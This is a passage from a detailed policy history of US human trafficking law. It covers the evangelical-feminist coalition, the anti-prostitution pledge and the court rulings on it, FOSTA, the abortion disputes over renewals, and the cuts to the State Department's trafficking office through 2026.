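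The House voted 371 to 1 for the package. ProPublica's *House Vote 518* lists 187 Republicans and 182 Democrats in favor, and 62 members not voting or voting "present". Mark Sanford, a South Carolina Republican, cast the only no vote. The roll call doesn't include his reason. His reputation for opposing federal spending offers a plausible explanation, but that is a guess. Even if it is right, his vote isn't evidence about the coalition, because the package contained a great deal of spending unrelated to trafficking.

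Packaging cannot explain much of this margin. The trafficking bill had already passed both chambers without a recorded vote before anyone attached VAWA to it, and the House had passed VAWA's renewal 415 to 3 in September, as Harkin reminded the Senate. Combining the bills mattered more for members who disliked one part. Five senators sided with Thompson over Aimee's Law, but none of them voted against the final report. A month before an election, few politicians would want to defend a vote against protecting battered women and enslaved children because of a clause about state prison terms.

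The lack of an organized opponent probably mattered most to the bill's passage, since traffickers do not lobby Congress. Sex-worker-rights feminists disliked the broad definition of sex trafficking, but the law's main penalties kept the distinction they had defended between forced and voluntary prostitution. Employers might have fought a law against bad working conditions, but they had much less reason to fight one that covered only labor obtained by force, fraud or coercion. Once the bill reached the floor, it would most likely have passed easily even without Colson and Steinem.

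The coalition did more to get the bill through Congress. In 1999, when the administration had a policy on trafficking but Congress had passed no law, the coalition's leaders won Armey's promise of a vote. Smith and Gejdenson, and later Brownback and Wellstone, gave each party a sponsor its members trusted. The evangelicals and feminists who lobbied for the bill also kept the dispute over prostitution from splitting its supporters during the eleven months it took to pass. Without the coalition, Congress might have passed a similar law some years later, perhaps with less about the sex trade and no provision for judging foreign governments.

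The two committee votes on visas test the coalition's influence better than the final vote does, because the parties disagreed about visas. Canady and the committee's chairman, Henry Hyde, were prominent opponents of abortion, and the coalition's evangelical members could expect both men to listen to them. Canady, Hyde and every other Republican present voted against the two amendments. Either amendment would have passed if two Republicans had switched their votes.

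## Applying the law: the dispute over prostitution after 2000

Less than three months after Clinton signed the TVPA, George W. Bush became president, and his officials carried out most of it. They could not change the two-tier definition without Congress, but they chose which groups received federal money, what American diplomats told other governments, and what laws the federal government recommended to the states. The abolitionists quickly won the president's support for their view of prostitution, then spent years trying to get it into criminal law.

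### The presidential directive

Laura Lederer, who had brought leading feminists into the campaign, became a senior adviser on human trafficking at the State Department, according to WGBH's speaker biography, *Laura Lederer*. Abolitionists, who had complained in the Clinton years that feminists of the other camp were making policy inside the government, now had one of their closest allies there.

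Bush set out the new policy in National Security Presidential Directive 22 (NSPD-22), *Combating Trafficking in Persons* (White House, 2002). He described it as "an abolitionist approach to trafficking in persons". He wrote that the government opposed prostitution and related activities, such as pimping and running brothels, because they contributed to trafficking and were "inherently harmful and dehumanizing". He also wrote that nobody should regulate them as a legitimate form of work.

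Writers give three different dates for the directive. The document is dated December 16, 2002, and the White House press office announced it on February 25, 2003, in *Trafficking in Persons National Security Presidential Directive* (2003). Some later accounts give February 25, 2002, which cannot be right, because Bush addressed the directive to the secretary of homeland security, among others, and Congress did not create that department until November 2002. Somebody probably copied the announcement date with the wrong year.

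Bush used the directive to answer, at least as presidential policy, the question the allies had postponed. But he adopted the TVPA's definitions unchanged, so a foreign woman who had agreed to work in an American brothel still could not get a victim's visa. The directive mattered more for organizations, because Bush told agencies to align their foreign aid priorities with it and gave them 90 days to draw up plans.

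### The anti-prostitution pledge

A few months later, in May 2003, Congress attached stronger conditions to funding when it passed the Global AIDS Act, the law behind Bush's $15 billion program against AIDS abroad. Chris Smith wrote two conditions on prostitution into the act. Groups could not use the money to promote the legalization or practice of prostitution, and they could not receive any unless they had a policy "explicitly opposing prostitution and sex trafficking". The act still let them offer sex workers HIV tests, treatment and condoms.

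The requirement to have such a policy became known as the anti-prostitution pledge. It also limited what groups could do with private money, since a group with a policy against prostitution could hardly use a private donor's grant to argue for legalization. Smith also wrote a less demanding rule for trafficking grants, which Congress adopted in December 2003 when it first renewed the TVPA. An applicant had to state that it did not promote, support or advocate legalizing or practicing prostitution, so it could qualify by taking no position, while a group that wanted AIDS money had to adopt a policy against prostitution. An organization that regarded sex work as work could not honestly meet either requirement.

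Health organizations objected that the pledge would drive away the people they most needed to reach. CARE, the International Rescue Committee and Save the Children protested in February 2005. In May Brazil turned down $40 million in American money. Its AIDS program employed sex workers to hand out condoms and information. "How could we ask prostitutes to take a position against themselves?" asked Pedro Chequer, who ran the program. In August more than 100 groups wrote to Bush in support of the pledge, including Concerned Women for America, the National Association of Evangelicals and the Salvation Army. Supporters argued that prostitution harms the people in it and should be ended rather than made safer, and that legalizing it raises the demand for trafficked women.

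Brazil's refusal shows that the pledge cost at least one successful program a large grant. It is much weaker evidence about the pledge's effect on infections, because nobody can observe what Brazil would have done with the money.

### The Supreme Court's two rulings

At first officials applied the pledge only to foreign groups, because the Justice Department doubted that the government could constitutionally impose it on American ones. The department reversed its position in September 2004, and from June 2005 the US Agency for International Development required the pledge from American groups too. Several sued, arguing that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. DKT International, a family planning organization, lost in a federal appeals court in 2007. The Alliance for Open Society International and Pathfinder International had more success, and their case reached the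 Supreme Court.

In 2013 the Court ruled for them, 6 to 2. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that Congress may decide what its money pays for, so it may forbid a group to spend a federal grant on campaigning for legal brothels. But the pledge, he wrote, required the group to adopt the government's belief, and a group can't profess a belief when it spends federal money and disown it when it spends other money. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that a government with a policy may pick partners who share it, just as a healthy-eating program need not hire a society of gourmets.

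The ruling did not cover the foreign affiliates of American charities. These affiliates often carry out the charities' work abroad and have the same name and logo, but they are separate organizations under local law. The charities argued that a pledge by an affiliate would be attributed to them. In 2020 the Court rejected this argument by 5 to 3. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and that the affiliates counted as foreign because they were legally separate from the charities. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in dissent that the speech was the American charities' own, because audiences abroad see them and their affiliates as a single organization.

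American groups can therefore take the AIDS money without the pledge and stay neutral on sex work. Foreign groups still need a policy against prostitution, including the legally separate affiliates of American charities. Congress exempted a few international bodies in 2004, among them the World Health Organization, other UN agencies and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria.

### The campaign to drop the force requirement

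The compromise of 2000 gave prosecutors no new charge to bring against a pimp who managed a consenting adult. By 2007 the abolitionists wanted to change that, but they met opposition from the Justice Department under George W. Bush, the president who had signed NSPD-22. In 2004 the department had drafted a model state anti-trafficking law that, like the TVPA, required proof of force, fraud or coercion in adult cases.

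On October 5, 2007, the Coalition Against Trafficking in Women (2007) sent the acting attorney general a letter of protest with about 100 signers. In January 2000 the feminists and the conservatives had written separately. This time Gloria Steinem, Catharine MacKinnon, Jessica Neuwirth of Equality Now and Kim Gandy, the president of NOW, signed the same letter as Beverly LaHaye, the founder of Concerned Women for America, and Barrett Duke of the Southern Baptist Convention. Michael Horowitz and Richard Cizik also signed, as did Jim Wallis, a progressive evangelical who led Sojourners, and John Miller, who had run the State Department's trafficking office under Bush.

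The signers argued that terrified women often cannot testify that someone coerced them, partly because many become emotionally attached to the men who control them. A law that depends on such testimony also gives a pimp a reason to frighten his victims more. They wanted prosecutors to charge traffickers under laws that require no proof of force, such as a District of Columbia law against making money from another person's prostitution and parts of the Mann Act of 1910. They also objected that the model law treated prostitution as a form of "labor or services", which in their view turned pimps into lawful employers.

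They also claimed that the department's work had brought no decline in trafficking inside the United States, though they had no way of knowing this. In the same letter they complained that the department had not sought money for a survey of the illegal sex trade, which might have shown whether trafficking had declined.

The U.S. Department of Justice (2007) replied on November 27 that its model law was meant to supplement state laws against pimping, and that no state had given up those laws when it adopted a trafficking law. The model law classed commercial sex as a service, not labor, and stated that nothing in it legalized prostitution. The department also denied that dropping the force requirement would make things much easier for victims. It said that Mann Act cases need no proof of force, yet prosecutors could seldom win one without the woman's testimony. Once she trusted them enough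 to talk, it argued, finding out about the coercion usually took little extra work.

That was the department's best argument, and it came from people who tried these cases. The department's claim to have had "no problems convicting traffickers" under the force requirement was less convincing, because it covered the cases prosecutors had brought, while the abolitionists were worried about the ones prosecutors never opened or had to drop.

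Abolitionists who admired NSPD-22 wanted to charge pimps with tax crimes, such as failing to file the wage forms that employers owe the government. The department answered that it would first have to prove that the pimp was the women's employer, and that the directive barred it from taking a position that made prostitution look like a job.

### The House bill and its opponents

The coalition found more sympathy in Congress. On October 18, 2007, Tom Lantos, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to renew the TVPA. The bill was named for William Wilberforce, the British campaigner against the slave trade. According to the Congressional Research Service, the existing crime would become "aggravated sex trafficking". A new crime, "sex trafficking", would cover anyone who persuaded, induced or enticed a person of any age into illegal prostitution, if the act affected interstate or foreign commerce.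 Prosecutors would not have to show force or a journey across state lines. The new crime would carry a maximum sentence of ten years.

Members of the coalition came to Washington on November 1 to lobby for changes of this kind. Ann Jordan, who ran the trafficking work at the human rights group Global Rights, told Christianity Today that their proposal assumed all prostitutes were victims. She said that coercion already included psychological coercion. She also asked where Congress would get the power to police ordinary prostitution, since federal trafficking law rested on the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery.

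The House passed the bill on December 4. Donna Hughes, who defended it in National Review's *Wilberforce Can Free Again* (2008), gives the vote as 405 to 2, but the Congressional Research Service states that there was no recorded vote. Hughes's tally is probably right, since a writer is unlikely to give such an exact figure for a vote that never took place.

Hughes called pimping an informal name for what the TVPA already defined as sex trafficking. On that reading, the bill only attached a penalty to a definition that Congress had approved in 2000. She objected that the existing law would suit the Netherlands, where brothels are legal. The bill would also have the State Department grade governments on their efforts to reduce demand for commercial sex. Abolitionists outside the coalition's leadership made a similar case. Prostitution Research & Education argued in *PRE Supports Federal Legal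 Response to Domestic as Well as International Trafficking* that force should bring a longer sentence but should not be the only basis for a conviction.

Hughes cited an FBI program that had produced 106 convictions in a year as evidence that federal agents could handle the work. But the program dealt with the prostitution of children, for which prosecutors already needed no proof of force. The convictions therefore did not show how the FBI would cope with cases involving adults, who made up most of the trade.

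The people against the clause were as odd a mixture as the people for it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *H.R. 3887, the William Wilberforce Trafficking Victims Protection Reauthorization Act*, an index page on its website, links to letters from prosecutors, police officers and human rights groups, and to an analysis by the conservative Heritage Foundation. Their reasons differed:

- **Prosecutors and police** wanted to keep ordinary prostitution cases local. The National District Attorneys Association and a group of state attorneys general both objected to a federal trafficking crime without force.
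- **Conservatives who wanted a smaller federal government** made a constitutional argument. The Heritage Foundation's *Human Trafficking Reauthorization Would Undermine Existing Anti-Trafficking Efforts and Constitutional Federalism* complained that the bill equated slavery with "run-of-the-mill sex crimes".
- **Human rights, immigrant and labor groups**, among them Human Rights Watch and the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organization in Florida, feared that prostitution cases would crowd out forced labor. State and local police made about 100,000 prostitution arrests a year, while the government estimated that traffickers brought 14,500 to 17,500 foreign victims into the country.
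- **Sex workers' groups** demonstrated outside Lantos's office. Hughes mentioned them in the same breath as pimps.

The U.S. Department of Justice (2007) had already told the House Judiciary Committee on November 9 that it did not need wider jurisdiction. It also opposed a clause opening federal crime victims' funds to women in prostitution, because uncoerced adults were not legally victims. The department was defending the 2000 act's distinction between coerced and uncoerced adults against both feminists and evangelicals.

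The figure of 100,000 arrests should be treated with some caution. Hughes was right that the bill did not make selling or buying sex a federal crime, so the arrests of women and their customers would not have become federal cases. But the clause covered anyone who persuaded or induced another person into prostitution, which could include a friend who arranged a single meeting by telephone. Federal prosecutors would have had to be quite restrained in applying it, and the coalition was already criticizing them for bringing too few cases.

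### What the 2008 act did

The Senate did not accept the new crime. Joseph Biden, then a Delaware senator, introduced a separate bill in May 2008. According to the Congressional Research Service, most of the criminal provisions in the final act came from that bill. Both chambers passed the compromise on December 10, and Bush signed it on December 23.

Congress kept force, fraud or coercion as the test for adults but widened the meaning of coercion. The "serious harm" that a trafficker threatens can now be psychological, financial or reputational, if it would compel a reasonable person in the victim's position to continue selling sex. An explanatory statement given to the House before the vote lists isolation, loss of sleep and exploiting someone's addiction as possible means of coercion. Prosecutors also no longer have to show that the trafficker knew that force would be used or that the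 victim was a child, because reckless disregard is enough.

This addressed part of the abolitionists' complaint. A pimp who controlled a woman by supplying her with drugs and threatening to expose her to her family could now face a trafficking charge even if he never hit her. But poverty alone still did not count as coercion.

The U.S. Congress' *110th Congress Public Law 457*, the text of the act, contains two other provisions. In one, Congress declared that nothing in federal trafficking law may be read to treat prostitution as a valid form of employment. In the other, it told the attorney general to promote a second model law for the states, on prostitution and pandering (procuring people for prostitution), based partly on the District of Columbia's code. The abolitionists had asked for more use of that code, and Congress responded with a recommendation to the states instead of a federal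 crime.

Labor advocates also gained from the act. Congress made it a crime to recruit foreign workers with false promises about a job in the United States, punishable by up to five years in prison. The explanatory statement describes workers stranded in fenced compounds, catching pigeons for food, while in debt for the fees they were charged to get the job. Their employers had deceived them but had not always coerced them enough for a trafficking charge. The same idea that someone can exploit another person's debt and poverty without using force had failed as a basis for the new sex trafficking offense.

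### FOSTA

Ten years later Congress did create a federal crime of promoting adult prostitution without proof of force, but only for people who run websites. Much of the sex trade had moved online, above all to Backpage, a classified advertising site. The 2008 act let victims sue anyone who knowingly benefited from a venture and should have known that it involved trafficking. But Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. In 2016 a federal appeals court relied on it to reject a suit against Backpage by three young women whom traffickers had advertised there when they were minors.

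Congress responded with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA. The House passed it 388 to 25 in February 2018, the Senate followed 97 to 2 in March, and President Donald Trump signed it on April 11. It stripped websites of the Section 230 defense against certain state prosecutions and certain suits by trafficking victims. It also created a crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, of running a website with the intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution. The maximum rises to 25 years if the operator promotes or facilitates the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards that the site is contributing to sex trafficking. Congress placed the new crime in the same chapter of the criminal code as the Mann Act, where Lantos's bill would have placed its own offense.

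FOSTA's supporters included both wings of the old alliance in a new form: the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which had begun in the 1960s as a religious campaign against pornography, and World Without Exploitation, a newer coalition of abolitionist feminists and survivors. Facebook and other technology companies dropped their opposition in late 2017. Sex workers' groups and civil liberties organizations stayed opposed. The Justice Department again had doubts, and just before the vote it warned the House that part of the text would require prosecutors to prove more in trafficking cases.

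| | Proof of force in adult cases | New crime without force |
|---|---|---|
| **TVPA, 2000** | Required | None |
| **House bill, 2007** | Required only for the "aggravated" offense | Persuading or inducing anyone into prostitution |
| **Wilberforce act, 2008** | Required, with a wider meaning of coercion | None |
| **FOSTA, 2018** | Required for sex trafficking | Running a website to promote or facilitate prostitution |

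Prosecutors rarely charged the new crime. The FBI seized Backpage on April 6, 2018, five days before Trump signed the law, and prosecutors relied on older statutes in that case. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in June 2021 that the Justice Department had brought one case under the new provision, against the operator of a site called CityXGuide. Officials said that the law was fairly new and that charges such as racketeering and money laundering had already worked well. The auditors also found that the online market had scattered to many sites, some abroad, which made evidence harder to gather.

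These figures greatly understate how much the law changed the behavior of websites. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements two days after the Senate vote to avoid the risk of prosecution over users' posts. Other sites deleted forums where sex workers had warned each other about dangerous clients. In 2023, five years after those forums disappeared, a federal appeals court upheld FOSTA by reading it narrowly, as covering people who aid and abet prostitution but not those who argue for it or give safety advice.

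Sex workers say that these closures left them poorer and in more danger. In *Erased* (2020), Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf reported on a survey of 98 people who sold sex and used the internet, and a smaller one of people who worked mainly on the street. About 72 percent of the online group described greater economic instability, and about a third reported more violence from clients. Sex workers ran the project, which probably won the trust of people who would avoid a university or government survey. But the participants chose to take part, many through activist networks, so those who had lost the most may have been the most likely to respond. The researchers also had no measurements from before 2018.

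The economists Scott Cunningham, Gregory DeAngelo and John Tripp used a stronger design to study a related question. Craigslist had opened its section for erotic services in different American cities at different times, so they could compare homicide trends in cities that had the section with trends in cities that did not yet have it. An early version of the study estimated that the section cut the number of women murdered by about 17 percent. That effect is suspiciously large, since partners or relatives commit many of these murders and most victims do not sell sex. The study also measured what happened when online advertising arrived, and removing it need not have the opposite effect.

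Nobody can cleanly separate the effects of FOSTA from those of the seizure of Backpage, which happened in the same few weeks and would have gone ahead without the new law. The survey respondents were describing the combined effects. Losing the sites probably hurt many people who sold sex by choice, but it is unknown how much of that harm Congress caused or how many trafficking victims the law helped.

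### The critics and the abolitionists' replies

Chuang, a legal scholar, calls the abolitionists' influence on policy ideological capture. In Chuang's account, an alliance of feminists, conservatives and evangelicals turned much of the movement against trafficking into a movement against prostitution by attaching conditions to American money and spreading a simple story about villains who force women and girls into sexual slavery. The story favors arrests as the remedy and draws attention away from the migrants whom employers exploit on farms and in private homes. Chuang considers control over the meaning of trafficking the alliance's greatest gain. Chuang doesn't side with those who see sex work as a job like any other, and faults both camps for arguing without evidence.

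This fits the directive and the pledge well, but it fits the criminal law less well. The abolitionists gained control of the government's grant-making but never of its prosecutions. When the alliance tried to remove the force requirement, the Justice Department, the police and most of the human rights movement stopped it, and the act that followed had a new protection for deceived foreign workers.

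Bernstein coined the term "carceral feminism" for a feminism that relies on police and prisons. In a passage quoted by the American history website Bunk, she also finds it ironic that secular feminists have taken up "family values". In her view, the two movements share a belief that sex belongs within the romantic couple. The 2007 letter partly supports the charge of carceral feminism. Most of its complaints were about too few prosecutions, though the signers also wanted more money for programs that serve survivors. The charge about family values looks overstated, because abolitionist feminists themselves criticized the traditional family.

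Melissa Ditmore, a researcher who has long worked with sex workers' organizations, has argued that feminists lost ground through the alliance. They lent their reputation to an administration that opposed them on most other subjects. Days after taking office in January 2001, Bush had restored a ban on family planning aid to foreign groups that perform or promote abortion. The anti-prostitution pledge similarly made American aid depend on what a foreign group does or says with money from other sources.

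The abolitionists believed that dropping the force requirement would protect women, because the requirement made the case against a violent man depend entirely on the victim. Hughes attributed the opposition largely to people who wanted legal prostitution, and argued that the House bill targeted recruiters and organizers, never the women. Her argument answers the claim that abolitionists wanted to punish sex workers, but it does not address what happens to a woman who sells sex when the police close the places where she finds clients. Cohen had raised that problem in criticizing brothel raids, and sex workers raised it again after FOSTA.

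### Who left, and who gained

Some of the early allies had drifted away by the time of the 2007 letter. The president of Planned Parenthood had signed feminist letters in 1999 and 2000, but nobody from the organization signed this one, and neither did David Saperstein, who had attended the first strategy meeting in the Capitol. Their absence does not prove a break, since the organizers may not have asked them to sign. The evidence about the moderates is firmer, because several complained to Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas about the campaign's turn against prostitution.

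Groups that might once have been partners were now on opposite sides. The International Rescue Committee, which helped trafficking victims in the United States, and the Center for Health and Gender Equity opposed both the pledge and the new federal crime. An official of Jewish Women International signed the coalition's letter, while the National Council of Jewish Women opposed the House clause. The National Coalition Against Domestic Violence also opposed it, although Congress had passed the TVPA in the same package as the renewal of the Violence Against Women Act. Many of these groups worked directly with victims and feared that a wider definition would spread limited money and police time over far more people.

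Whittier predicts that when opponents cooperate, the side with more power and better-placed allies gains more. We can't tell from the directive and the pledge which partner gained more. They came from a conservative president and a congressman who opposed abortion, which seems to fit the prediction, but the abolitionist feminists wanted both measures too. The force requirement doesn't test the prediction either, because both partners wanted the same change and both lost to the Justice Department.

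The better test is a point on which the partners' priorities differed. Abolitionist feminists had always wanted governments to prosecute buyers and pimps but stop punishing women in prostitution. Conservative Christians cared more about suppressing the trade, and most states already punished both buyers and sellers. In the 2008 act Congress left every state criminal law in force, including the laws under which police arrest the women. It also told the attorney general to send every state the District of Columbia code as a model, and that code made selling sex a crime.

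## Renewing the law: abortion and lapsed authority since 2011

Congress renewed the TVPA in 2003, 2005 and 2008 without a fight over abortion, the subject the allies had agreed to set aside in 1999. A renewal mainly extends the authorization to fund the law's programs. The law's criminal provisions and visas stay in force if a renewal is late, and Congress can keep paying for programs whose authorization has run out.

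But the allies had never kept abortion entirely out of the law. The law gives certified victims the same benefits as refugees, including contraception, and abortion in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. The government had to decide whom to hire to arrange that care.

### The Catholic bishops' contract

In 2006 the Department of Health and Human Services hired the US Conference of Catholic Bishops to run services for trafficking victims nationwide. *A New Form of "Ideological Capture"* (Bewley 2014), by a former reporter who had covered the dispute, is the fullest account. The bishops wrote in their proposal that the groups they paid could not "provide or refer for abortion services or contraceptive materials". Some officials worried about this, but the department considered their proposal stronger than the only other one, from the Salvation Army. Over more than five years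 the bishops received about $16 million and worked with over 100 organizations. They did not exclude groups that offered abortion or contraception, but they refused to reimburse them for those services.

In 2009 the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts sued the department for letting the bishops impose their religion on contractors and victims. A federal court agreed in 2012, but an appeals court threw out the case as moot because the contract had ended.

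President Obama's officials had changed the rules by then. In May 2011 they announced a "strong preference" for applicants who would offer victims all legal gynecological and obstetric care. In October they gave the new grants to three other organizations, although reviewers had given the bishops' application the second-highest score. The grants came to about 4 percent of the anti-trafficking money Congress had authorized that year.

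Abortion opponents were already paying attention to trafficking. In January 2011 the anti-abortion group Live Action sent people posing as sex traffickers to at least twelve Planned Parenthood clinics and filmed the visits. In one video a New Jersey clinic manager advised a supposed trafficker on getting medical exams for underage girls without alerting the police. Planned Parenthood fired the manager and said most of the videos were doctored. The House voted to cut off the organization's federal money, but the Senate did not. Chris Smith, who wrote the TVPA, told the House he found the videos "appalling".

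Bewley argues that the abolitionists had helped make this possible. They had turned trafficking into an issue about women and sexual morality, which made abortion easier to bring in, and had put opponents of abortion at the head of the movement. Bewley borrows Chuang's phrase "ideological capture" and warns that abortion opponents might take over trafficking policy as opponents of prostitution had. Bewley's argument explains why the law was vulnerable better than it explains the timing, since the same people had led the movement through three quiet renewals. Many conservatives blamed the department for bringing abortion into the issue.

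### The case for each side

The bishops' supporters argued mainly from religious freedom. They said the department had passed over a highly rated applicant because of its beliefs, and Smith called the decision "pro-abortion favoritism". Some also argued from consent. Steven Wagner, who had run the department's trafficking program under President Bush, wrote that a woman under a trafficker's control cannot give informed consent to an abortion, and that the abortion only helps the trafficker put her back to work. As in the campaign against pornography, conservatives used a feminist argument for a purpose most feminists opposed.

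Abortion-rights advocates replied that many traffickers control women by denying them reproductive care, so letting a survivor make her own decision helps her recover. Many victims also speak little English and depend on the funded groups to find a doctor. If those groups can't make a referral, the women may get no care.

Wagner's argument is the weaker of the two conservative ones. Traffickers force women to have abortions, but most women who reach a government-funded program have already escaped. The argument from religious freedom is stronger, because a group can be very good at finding housing and lawyers for victims and still object to abortion. But Smith was in an awkward position to make it, because he had written the anti-prostitution pledge. The department's preference was less demanding of groups than the pledge, since it concerned only care that the grant paid for. Nobody knows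 how many victims the bishops' rule affected, because the department did not count requests for abortion or contraception.

### The lapse of 2011 and the renewal of 2013

Smith and his Senate counterparts had introduced renewal bills in the summer of 2011, each with more than 40 cosponsors. After the grant decision, work on the bills stalled, and the law's spending authority expired. In December Smith introduced another version, which would have moved victim services to the Justice Department and added a conscience clause. The clause would have barred the government from denying money to a group for refusing to provide, or refer people to, anything it objected to on religious or moral grounds. The sixteen members who signed on, all Republicans, could not pass the bill but were able to block the renewal.

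The renewal began to move again in December 2012, after the presidential election, when Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, backed it in the Senate. He and Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, first tried to pass it without a conscience clause. Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, blocked the bill because of its cost, although it cut spending by a third.

In February 2013 Leahy attached the renewal to a bill extending the Violence Against Women Act. He used a type of amendment that other senators generally cannot amend, so nobody could add a conscience clause. The Senate accepted the amendment 93 to 5 and passed the bill 78 to 22. Rubio voted against the bill, though it contained his own measure.

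Congress had also passed the TVPA together with the Violence Against Women Act in 2000, but by 2013 many Republicans opposed the domestic violence law for separate reasons. Concerned Women for America, the Family Research Council and the bishops wrote to House members about the missing conscience clause. Smith, who wrote the TVPA, and 137 other House Republicans then voted against renewing it. In his speech that day, he objected to cutting funding for the State Department's trafficking office and moving some of its duties elsewhere. Advocates who had worked on the bill told Bewley that the missing clause was his main reason. This is plausible, since he introduced a rival bill with the clause on the same day, but they were guessing at his motives.

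### The Justice for Victims of Trafficking Act of 2015

Two years later, a dispute over abortion held up another trafficking bill, one that did not renew the TVPA. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, proposed charging people convicted of trafficking and related crimes $5,000 each and putting the money into a fund for victims. His bill applied the Hyde Amendment to the fund. Congress attaches this rule to spending bills every year to stop federal money from paying for abortions, except after rape or incest or to save the woman's life. The bill applied the rule by citing two sections of an earlier spending law and did not contain the word "abortion".

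Democrats objected after the bill had left committee, and accused Republicans of slipping the clause in. Cornyn replied that the text had been public for about a month before the committee considered it. Some Democrats had cosponsored the bill, so their staff should have caught the reference, but Democrats complained that Republicans had omitted it from their description of the changes. Democrats also argued that the Hyde Amendment covered taxpayers' money, not fines paid by criminals. Republicans pointed to similar language in other recent laws.

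The practical stakes for victims were small, because a woman pregnant through forced prostitution would normally fall under the rape exception. Both parties were fighting over a precedent. Republicans also refused to hold a vote on Loretta Lynch, whom Obama had nominated for attorney general in November 2014, until the Senate settled the dispute.

The senators settled the dispute by dividing the money. Fines could pay for victims' services other than health care, and health care could be funded with money appropriated by Congress, to which the Hyde Amendment already applied. This let Republicans say that no money in the fund would pay for abortions the amendment barred, and Democrats say that the amendment did not extend to private money. Bewley had suggested something similar in 2014, with one pot for health care and another for services the bishops could provide in good conscience. The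 Senate passed the bill 99 to 0 on April 22, 2015, and then confirmed Lynch. The House passed it 420 to 3 in May.

### The Frederick Douglass bill

In January 2019 President Trump signed another renewal, which Smith had written and named after the abolitionist Frederick Douglass. The Helsinki Commission's *Smith Authors New Comprehensive American Law to Combat Trafficking* puts the law's cost at $430 million over four years. Several of its main spending authorizations expired at the end of fiscal year 2021.

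The lapse is still only partial. According to the Alliance to End Slavery and Trafficking (ATEST 2026), a coalition of American groups, the expired provisions mainly covered the health department's programs for victims, including the national trafficking hotline, and the State Department's trafficking office, which writes the TIP Report.

In February 2025, Smith introduced H.R. 1144 to renew the programs, with Kweisi Mfume, a Maryland Democrat. A version prepared for a House vote that September, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frederick Douglass Trafficking Victims Prevention and Protection Reauthorization Act of 2025* (2025), would extend them through 2030 and raise several yearly amounts by more than half. It would also limit the sanctions on the worst-ranked governments, sparing aid that private groups deliver for purposes such as food and health. Smith's first bills were much stricter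 on aid. The September version's table of contents lists no conscience clause.

The bill has not become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in July 2025, according to *Reps. Mfume, Smith Advocate for Passing the Frederick Douglass Trafficking Victims Prevention* (2026), from Rep. Kweisi Mfume's office, but in April 2026 the two sponsors were still asking Speaker Mike Johnson for a floor vote. In 2025 the Senate also tried adding the law's international provisions to its annual defense bill, but the House did not agree. On September 3, 2026, *Smith marks 188th anniversary of Frederick Douglass' escape from slavery* (2026), from Rep. Chris Smith's office, still described what the bill would do "once enacted". If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

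Congress did pass a narrower bill, the Trafficking Survivors Relief Act, which Trump signed on January 23, 2026. According to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 4323 and H.R. 6938 Signed into Law* (2026), victims can now ask federal courts to cancel convictions and erase arrest records for certain crimes they committed as a direct result of being trafficked. In 2000, the conferees dropped a House provision meant to keep victims from being punished in the first place.

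### The State Department's office and its reports

In 2025 the Trump administration cut more than half the staff of the trafficking office and merged it into another bureau, according to ATEST. The administration also closed the anti-trafficking unit of the US Agency for International Development, which had overseen about $47 million in programs in 24 countries, and ended more than $500 million in Labor Department grants to fight forced and child labor. In June 2026 Barbera Thornhill, Trump's nominee to lead the trafficking office, told senators that bipartisan commitment was "our strongest tool" (*Statement of Ms. Barbera Thornhill*, 2026).

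The TVPA requires the State Department to send Congress the TIP Report by June 30 each year. The 2025 edition came out at the end of September, without the usual launch event, the awards for people who fight trafficking, or the section on LGBTQ victims. AIM's *The 2025 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2025), a guide by an anti-trafficking organization, attributes the delay to staff cuts that hindered the report's preparation. But ATEST's *TIP Report Release Reveals Serious Perils for America's Anti-trafficking Efforts* (2025) states that the department had finished the report that spring, before the staff cuts. If so, officials probably held back a finished document, and the effect of the cuts would show in later editions.

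The department kept the United States in Tier 1, the group of governments that meet the minimum standards, but noted fewer federal prosecutions and a significant drop in convictions. It did not mention the cuts, many of which had begun before the period under review ended in March 2025. ATEST urged it to consider moving the country down to Tier 2 the next year, arguing that any other government that cut back so sharply would lose the top ranking.

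The 2026 report was also more than three months late. The U.S. State Department's *Release of the 2026 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2026), dated October 8, emphasizes criminal organizations and "repressive regimes". The department kept China in Tier 3, the lowest group, citing forced labor and the detention of minorities, according to webindia123's *US State Department report keeps China in Tier 3 over forced labour* (2026). *U.S. Human Trafficking Report Highlights Cuban Recruitment for Mercenary Roles in Ukraine* (Nunez, 2026) reports that Cuba was in Tier 3 for the seventh year in a row. The yearly assessment of foreign governments that conservatives won in 2000 has therefore survived, though a smaller office now produces it.

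Services for victims inside the United States have suffered too. In November 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal's office accused the administration of withholding over $130 million (*Blumenthal Releases Damning New Report Showing How Trafficking Survivors Suffer*, 2026). Rothchild (2026), who writes about trafficking policy, reports that Congress had provided about $179 million in Justice Department grants for trafficking victims over two fiscal years, and that the department had not awarded about three-quarters of it. Rothchild also reports that about 95 service providers still receive these grants, compared with more than 300 when the program is fully funded. Renewing the TVPA would not by itself release the grants, since Congress had already approved the money. Over 59,000 T visa applications are also awaiting a decision, according to the U.S. Committee for Refugees and Immigrants (2026).

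ATEST also credits the administration with setting up a $200 million fund, from assets seized in the Backpage case, to compensate people sold through the site, and with blocking more imports made with forced labor. ATEST's members run anti-trafficking programs and have an interest in the grants, which may bias its judgment of the cuts but is hardly a reason to dismiss them.

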